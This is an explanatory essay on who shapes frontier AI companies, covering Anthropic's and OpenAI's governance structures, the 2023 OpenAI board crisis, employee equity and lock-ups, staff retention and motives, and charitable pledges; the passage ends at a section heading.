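In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. This measure improves on counting code, which can be the easy part of research, because it accounts for how much of a task the model directs. But Anthropic did the rating with its own models, which may score similar models' work too highly. Outsiders also can't repeat the exercise without the company's internal records.

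Staff still set the agents' goals and answer for the results, and checking the agents' work has become a large part of their job. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees outside the technical departments would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Instead, they build tools to summarise and monitor the work. Hiring managers say they now look more for judgement and independence and less for coding skill. The 90% figure does not measure how much of the code a person has read, which matters more for safety.

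### Does it matter who builds it?

People often argue that a narrow workforce will overlook harms to people unlike itself. The usual example is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), two outside researchers who are both Black women, tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time but almost never misclassified lighter-skinned men. The companies had released the programs with this flaw, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because better testing by any team would have found the same problem.

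Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested the question more directly in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*. About 400 engineers each built a program to predict people's mathematics scores, and the researchers randomly varied each engineer's training data, incentives and reminders about bias. Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Programs by women and by engineers from minorities were no less biased than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from different groups gave better results. On this evidence, hiring a few people from an under-represented group will not remove bias from a product, though a mixed team may avoid all making the same mistake.

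Expertise may matter more for some harms. Anthropic hires specialists in sensitive fields to try to elicit dangerous information from its models before release, at salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A spokesperson said such people understand the harms and how AI could advance them. A chemist would presumably spot a dangerous chemistry answer that a software engineer would miss. Nobody has published a comparison of how many problems a lab finds with and without these specialists.

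The evidence on whose preferences train a model is better, because some researchers have recorded who the raters were. In OpenAI's 2022 study, 19 of the 40 or so contractors answered a survey about themselves. OpenAI has published less about the ages and nationalities of its thousands of employees. Of the 19, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

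In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. Models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people than the untuned models did. The raters' own views may have caused this shift, and so may OpenAI's instructions to them, since raters who follow a company's guidelines partly pass on its preferences.

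Anthropic has increasingly relied on written principles, with an AI model judging which of two answers follows them better. This shifts influence from raters to whoever writes the principles, usually a few staff. In 2023 the company tried asking the public instead. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. About half of the public's rules overlapped with the company's. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and mathematics.

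## Who controls the companies, and can they put safety above profit?

Raters and engineers influence how a model behaves, but executives decide when to release it. A board of directors can dismiss the executives, and in most companies the shareholders elect the board. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed this arrangement because their founders worried that shareholders would push for profit at the expense of safety.

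### What directors owe to shareholders and to the public

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Directors must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for personal gain (the duty of loyalty). The founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist tried to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware court struck down one of the measures they had used and held that directors of a for-profit company can't openly refuse to maximise its value for shareholders.

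Ordinary boards still have a lot of freedom. Under the "business judgment rule", courts don't second-guess an informed, honest decision with some rational link to the company's interests. Alphabet's board could hold back a model for a year and explain that an accident would ruin the brand. It would run into trouble if it admitted expecting shareholders to lose from the delay even in the long run.

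Harm to outsiders doesn't count for its own sake. In 2024 the same court dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, who argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its products did to the wider economy because most of its shareholders also owned shares in other companies.

In 2013, Delaware created the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly accept a loss to protect the public.

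But the public can't use this law to sue directors who fail to protect them. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund or a campaigning foundation could easily afford.

Such suits are rare for other reasons too. A court will uphold a decision by informed, disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it, and very few release decisions would fail that test. A successful suit would usually lead to a court order or a payment to the company, so the shareholders who sue would gain little, as would lawyers who work for a share of the winnings. Shareholders also tend to profit from the decisions that a public-minded plaintiff would challenge.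 As a result, the law rarely forces directors to be cautious, although it protects those who are.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Musk's xAI started as one in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later.

### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's prospectus describes on its cover.

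| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders ("Founder LLC") | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
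| N | Mostly business partners that have invested | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's first confidential draft left control with the trust alone, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later amendment gave the founders a share of control by adding Class F. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing. Without special votes, the founders could have lost control as other investors bought in.

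Class F keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can usually decide. Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* (2026), a report on the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if those holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, Class F also divides 60 to 40, and the result is the same as if Class F had not voted.

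Anthropic's founders can elect only a minority of its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority through its Class T share. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic created it in 2023 and increased the number of directors it could elect in stages.

The trustees can't dismiss Amodei or cancel a release themselves. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove any employee. To stop a release that management wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people willing to overrule the chief executive, and the release could easily happen before they managed to do either.

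The trust has sometimes been slow to use its powers. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors developers, complained in a 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that two trustees had left months earlier without being replaced and that the trust had not filled an empty board seat. Mowshowitz argues that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

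The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it can lapse. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins. Anthropic then takes back the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust keeps its majority, and Class A holders elect the other directors and decide general matters. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need at least two annual elections to win most of the seats open to shareholders.

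### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The prospectus cover only partly supports this. The founders' 50.1% applies to the election of directors "other than the Class T directors", so they can't vote out the trust's majority. Employees vote only on "certain limited matters", which the cover doesn't list.

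The founders and employees could still overrule the trust by amending the charter to remove its powers, but only if the charter lets them do so without the trustees' consent. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would weaken its rights, so the trustees could otherwise block the change.

Before the listing, investors could end the trust and remove its directors with a supermajority vote, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The AI Lab Watch post found that changing the charter's rules on the trust required approval from 75% of the board and a special shareholder vote. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-compiled reference site, describes two ways to win that vote. One included the consent of 75% of the founders' voting stock, and the other required 85% of all voting power.

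A joint vote of founders and employees would fit this pattern, and it would explain why Class E shares expire with Class F. Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that the founders and staff have an emergency power to change the trust. They can't use it to reverse an individual decision by the trust's directors. If the 75% board requirement survived the listing, those directors could also block a change to the trust.

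Anthropic's structure does more to let its leaders be cautious than to make them be cautious. Investors who object when Amodei delays a model can't outvote the founders or elect a new board majority. But if he releases a model too early, only the directors can overrule him, and they depend largely on his staff for information. The trustees can act only through those directors.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

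Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit so that the need for financial returns would not steer its research. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations, and training large models would cost far more.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a limit on what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. A $10 million investment, for example, could return at most $1 billion. The non-profit's board controlled the whole group and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

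On Friday 17 November 2023, four of that board's six directors used its power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned as the company's president the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

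Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow both men unless the directors resigned and brought them back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI who wanted one. They also claimed that the directors had told executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission".

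The staff had money at stake that week. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a tender offer, which lets employees of an unlisted company sell some of their shares. The planned price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Altman lost his board seat but regained it in March 2024. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his reinstatement to pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and staff with valuable equity.

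These events are the clearest test so far of a board designed to resist commercial interests, but they don't show how much those interests mattered. An employee could have signed to save the share sale, out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had never explained itself. It is also unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, including about the company's safety processes. Gioino reports that when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, former directors also testified about being misled.

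The directors reversed their decision because almost the entire staff could move to a company that had computing capacity and would pay them, not because a court or shareholder vote forced them to. Even if a charter takes away investors' votes, employees can still leave and investors can still refuse to provide more money.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Because they oversee charities, they had more leverage over OpenAI than over an ordinary company.

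In the October 2025 restructuring, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shares with no profit cap replaced the old investments. At that point the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them.

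Altman and his executives can hold back a model, and so can the company's board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the company's rules would allow it. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that directors would consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this commitment goes further than Anthropic's balancing duty.

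Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the arrangement changes much. In Gioino's article, he points out that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and that Altman selected the current board. Overruling the company would therefore fall mostly to its own directors. If OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, Fried wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

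Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, warn that directors who protect a mission can end up harming it. Their example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had independent directors who could overrule its owner, Unilever. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

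Fried prefers Anthropic's trust because investors could abolish it, which gives the trustees a reason not to go too far. But this would make the trust weakest when a safety decision was most expensive, and it exists to protect those decisions. Since the listing, the founders' 50.1% has also made it much harder for outside investors to abolish the trust on their own.

In 2023 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried clients and investors that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. The trust's directors would have the legal right to dismiss Amodei, but if they did, the staff might leave with him.

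### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta and Alphabet have no equivalent of the trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds around 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can elect the whole board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together have just over half the votes at Alphabet through similar shares.

Meta announced in October 2026 that it would pay a dividend in new non-voting shares. The plan would let Zuckerberg sell or give away shares without losing control, and a shareholder challenged it in court within a week, according to The Legal 500. Control of SpaceX is concentrated in Musk, while seven founders share control of Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

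A lab inside a large company answers to whoever controls the parent company. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Page and Brin's votes protect Alphabet's management from outside investors but don't give DeepMind's researchers the power to refuse a launch.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

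Some critics argue that corporate structure hardly matters because frontier AI is so expensive. A developer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, which it can get only with backing from investors and cloud companies that expect a return. If it repeatedly gives up revenue for safety, these backers will prefer a rival, and it will fall behind. Even if nobody involved is greedy or dishonest, the companies still at the frontier will be those that acted like profit-maximisers, regardless of their charters.

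OpenAI's history supports the argument. It created its for-profit arm because donations had run short, and it removed the cap on profits when it needed more capital. Fried observes that nobody chose the resulting structure as the best possible one. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, later founded their own AI companies, and neither adopted a structure with mission guardians. Anthropic has more freedom, but Google can still tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets.

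The main reply is that founders who can't lose a shareholder vote can refuse a profitable release. Anthropic's backers invested even though the company had told them it might put its mission first. The company warns in its prospectus that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To stay at the frontier, a developer has to earn enough to pay for its next model, but that may be much less than the most it could earn.

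How far a company can put safety above profit depends on how much money it would lose by doing so. Anthropic could probably afford to delay one model by several months. But several years of weaker sales would leave it unable to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered, and the founders' votes couldn't make up the shortfall.

Although voting control protects the founders from other shareholders, they may also not want to refuse, because they have their own interest in the share price. Financial Express lists more than 240 million Class A shares for each of them, including some options, so a one-dollar fall in the price costs each founder about $240 million on paper. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate AI research. If he is right, the founders have already decided not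 to slow down alone, even though they have the most freedom to do so.

Insulated founders also have fewer people who can correct them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledges that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that its structure makes it harder for shareholders to remove directors.

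Some investors press companies to be safer. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Many investors usually side with management, so the activists' proposals might have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. But he held a majority of the votes and could defeat any proposal on his own. Anthropic's founders can also defeat any shareholder proposal, but they can't remove the directors the trust elects, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive.

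## What do employees gain from their company's success, and what else motivates them?

Anthropic and OpenAI pay their staff partly in equity, so employees' wealth depends on the share price, as the wealth of Anthropic's founders does. For thousands of employees, this equity is now worth far more than their salaries. Few of them decide when to release a model, but they build and test the models, and their company could hardly stay at the frontier without them.

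### Salary, equity and vesting

OpenAI advertises salaries above $500,000 a year for some technical jobs, according to Mint. At Anthropic, base pay for "staff" software engineers, a senior grade, runs from $350,000 to $850,000, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

Equity is usually the larger part of the pay package. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year and totaled 46% of the company's projected revenue. With roughly 4,000 employees, that comes to about $6 billion. Google's stock compensation was about 15% of revenue in the year before its 2004 listing.

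Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of stock compensation for 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That was about 26% of its revenue, but it excludes restricted stock units, because accounting rules let the company postpone recording their cost until it goes public.

A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share, so unlike an option it keeps some value even if the price falls after the grant. The options Anthropic had granted by the end of 2023 had an average purchase price of 52 cents, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), a Reuters report. At the listing price of $83, they were worth an average of $82.48 each. The purchase price depends on when an employee joined, not on seniority. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private shares,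 expects the earliest junior staff to do better than senior people who joined just before the listing.

Employees usually gain ownership of their equity in instalments over four years, a process called vesting. People who leave early give up whatever has not yet vested. Many companies hold back the first instalment until a new employee has stayed for a year. OpenAI cut that wait to six months and then abolished it in December 2025.

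Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years too, but they had a second condition, that the company go public. Staff with these units therefore had a direct reason to want the listing to go ahead.

### Tender offers and lock-ups

Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so the company may arrange a tender offer. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Mint reported that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 received about a third of the money, and the others received roughly $8 million each on average.

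OpenAI made staff wait two years before they could sell shares, so this sale was the first chance for many who had joined after the launch of ChatGPT. An earlier $10 million limit on sales had frustrated some top researchers. OpenAI said it tripled the limit because investors wanted more shares.

Anthropic's sales were smaller. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, with a $2 million limit per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion, and by the listing it was worth about 24 times as much. An employee who sold $2 million of shares in 2025 gave up as much as $49 million, or somewhat less given the new shares Anthropic has issued since. Anthropic later arranged more sales, bringing the total before it went public to billions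 of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

After a listing, existing holders usually have to wait again because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period, commonly 180 days. It is meant to stop a rush of insider sales from pushing the price down. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages rather than all at once. The table combines the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* with the rules for staff in Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

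| Who | When | How much they may sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff other than founders | First trading day, 19 November 2026 | Up to 10% of their holding |
| Staff other than founders | After the 2026 results, early in 2027 | Up to another 35% |
| Staff other than founders | Later | The rest, for most staff only under a pre-set trading plan |
| Founders | After the first-quarter 2027 results, or after 180 days if sooner | Up to 29% of the shares under lock-up |
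| Founders | After the third-quarter 2027 results, or after 365 days if sooner | The rest |

An employee with $44 million of vested shares could therefore sell $4.4 million on the first day and another $15.4 million after the annual results, if the price stayed at $83. They would have to hold the remaining $24.2 million in Anthropic shares for longer.

A trading plan sets in advance the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Companies usually require such plans only for senior managers. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to some Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the plans could let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, because staff couldn't quickly trade on it.

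The founders probably sold some shares in the listing. Existing holders sold 23.65 million shares, which matches the number the seven founders had planned to sell. At the final price, each founder would have received about $280 million.

### How much Anthropic's staff own

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion and its employees held some $232 billion of equity, an average of $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). A typical employee has much less than that. If the total includes the seven founders, who own about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million. Early staff with cheap options also raise the average.

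Anthropic's prospectus doesn't list individual holdings for ordinary staff, so outside firms have had to model them. Their estimates differ widely, even at similar valuations. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports one set of figures from Hill, and Khaleej Times reports a very different set from the same firm.

| Estimate | Valuation assumed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 400 early hires with $100 million or more | $1.5 trillion | CNBC, in Fore |
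| 598 non-founder employees with $100 million or more | Up to $1.4 trillion | Hill, in Khaleej Times |
| About 50 early employees with $100 million or more, 1,200 with $10 million or more | Over $1.5 trillion | Hill, in Financial Express |
| About 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million of vested equity, before tax | $1.35 trillion | Sacra, in Khaleej Times |

Anthropic has disclosed firmer figures. On 30 September 2026, holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Nearly two-fifths of the gains still depended on the holders staying at the company.

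These sums change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed 17.1% above the issue price on their first day, then fell by as much as 10% before trading opened the next morning, as investors feared that insiders would sell, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026).

### What a delay costs an employee

Owning shares could affect an employee's view of a release. Suppose an employee owns $40 million of shares in a company with a finished model. Delaying the release for more tests would lower the share price by 2%, but it would remove a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company.

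Cost of the delay: 2% × $40 million = $0.8 million

Expected cost of the accident: 1% × $40 million = $0.4 million

If only the value of the shares mattered, the employee should want to release now. The delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than a 2% chance of ruin. This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, so the result is the same whether the accident harms nobody else or kills a thousand people.

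However, most people would mind losing everything much more than they would mind 50 losses of 2%. Economists often allow for this by measuring satisfaction with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. If the employee has another $1 million in savings, the comparison becomes:

Delay: ln(41) − ln(40.2) ≈ 0.020

Accident: 1% × (ln(41) − ln(1)) ≈ 0.037

Now the accident weighs nearly twice as much as the delay, and the employee should prefer to wait. If the employee first sells half the shares and keeps the cash, the figures become 0.010 and 0.007, and an immediate release looks better again. Lock-ups are meant to protect the share price, but they may also make employees care more about the company's survival by keeping them from selling.

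Selling shares also makes it easier for employees to object or quit. Someone with $20 million in the bank can refuse a task or resign without worrying about rent, while a recent recruit with a mortgage and mostly unvested equity has more to lose by objecting.

Vesting over several years should reward staff for thinking about the company's future at the end of that period, but it works less well close to the date of a sale. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found that chief executives released about 20% more discretionary news in months when they were due to sell equity, and that the extra news was positive. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so they probably didn't choose them to coincide with good news. An AI company's staff might similarly hope for a successful launch just before they can sell a large block of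 their shares, though the study covered only chief executives.

The example also assumes that investors would value a company less after a short delay, which they may not do, especially if it has more customers than it can serve. A single employee rarely decides a release, so any effect would come from thousands of people with the same interest, as may have happened when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023.

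### Competition for researchers

Companies also use money to hire staff away from each other. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers for Meta's new superintelligence team, and Mint reports that some top researchers received offers worth $300 million. Such packages typically spread the money over several years and pay much of it in stock.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati. The Journal reported in August 2025 that Meta had offered him up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta that October.

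OpenAI responded with one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. According to The Verge, about 1,000 researchers and engineers were eligible, and OpenAI would pay the bonuses in instalments over two years. This works like vesting, since an employee who leaves after six months gives up most of the bonus.

Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff. He said it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person. He also said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to the mission. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Zuckerberg had hired two people from Anthropic by August 2025, both former Meta employees.

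The most cited figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analysed LinkedIn profiles. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the share of staff still at each company two years after joining. The last column compares how fast each company was gaining engineers with how fast it was losing them.

| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
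| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention is too small to mean much, though the gap with OpenAI is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, and the company had only about 85 employees at the start of 2023, so two more departures would have lowered the rate by more than two percentage points.

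SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Company size and growth could explain part of this, because a larger company has more people who can leave and a fast-growing one has more jobs to offer. SignalFire published these findings in May 2025, before Meta's offers and long before Anthropic's listing.

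Loyalty to the mission and the prospect of financial gain may both explain why Anthropic kept its staff. In August 2025 the company was worth about $170 billion, and its value has since risen nearly ninefold. An employee who refused a rival's offer then and kept $10 million of Anthropic equity could have had more than $80 million at the listing, before dilution. Nobody could have counted on that in 2025, but people expected growth. Zuhayeer Musa, a co-founder of the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, said at the time that candidates might see more upside at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which was already worth several times as much.

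### Interest in the work

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, told The New Yorker in 2015 that he expected political systems to misuse AI. When asked why he kept working on AI, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Many scientists would recognise the feeling, and economists have tried to measure how much they value it.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual young biologists had received. Employers that let researchers publish their findings offered the same person roughly 20% to 25% less pay. The most able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom, so comparing different people hides this trade-off. For *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,400 doctoral students in science and engineering and found that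 some would give up much more pay than others to publish.

Employees can be interested in both the work and the money. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) studied more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates in industry jobs. Those who cared about intellectual challenge produced more innovations, as did those who cared about income.

Most researchers don't have to choose between money and curiosity when they join a frontier lab. These labs pay more than universities and also have the most computing power, which researchers need for large experiments. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that recruits asked for few people to manage and as many chips as possible. Taking a job at a lab is thus weak evidence of which motive matters more to someone, because either could lead them to take it.

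Some researchers have cited safety when explaining why they changed labs. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He then moved to Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, joined Anthropic from DeepMind and wrote that its staff cared about the same safety problems as he did and would let him work on them, according to *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*, a Chinese-language article by 王 based on Business Insider's reporting. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic to concentrate on safety, but soon left for Thinking Machines.

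These are public statements by prominent people, and researchers who moved for the money had little reason to write a blog post about it.

Status matters too, though nobody has measured it well at the labs. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks engineers follow whichever company has the most admired model at the time. If he is right, a company that holds back its best model may find it harder to recruit, in addition to losing sales.

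### Belief in the benefits

Many people who work on AI think it will do more good than harm. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

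Belief in both large benefits and large dangers is therefore common in the field, not just among people with equity in a lab. But the survey covered published researchers in general, and its questions were about their predictions, not their reasons for doing the work. No comparable survey of lab staff appears to exist.

Anthropic tries to learn what motivates job candidates by asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to Axios. One anonymous candidate admitted online that they wouldn't be happy. Few employees would be, and since the question is now public, candidates know which answer the company hopes for. Amodei has reportedly worried that large rewards could make it harder to keep people who care about the mission.

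### Giving the money away

Pledges to charity are better evidence of motives than interviews because they cost the donor money. The seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity was worth about $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Each founder would still keep about $4 billion.

Other Anthropic employees have pledged shares worth perhaps $23 billion, roughly a tenth of what the staff own, according to a TechCrunch estimate in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic agreed to add three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff, which could add another $53 billion. In OpenAI's October 2025 share sale, some employees donated the shares they couldn't sell to donor-advised funds, accounts from which the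 donor recommends gifts to charities.

Some of this money may not reach charities soon. The founders' pledges aren't binding, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Pledges also don't remove the founders' interest in a high share price, since a fall would leave less for the causes they support. Generosity could even make a donor more willing to take risks. Another million dollars hardly changes the life of someone with $40 million, but it could buy about as many malaria nets as the million before it. Someone who plans to give nearly everything away may therefore weigh gains and losses as in the first version of the example above, where an immediate release was the better choice.

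TechCrunch expects much of the staff's money to go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. If that happens, some of the organisations that study the dangers of AI will have larger budgets when an AI company's shares rise.

### "Others will build it anyway"

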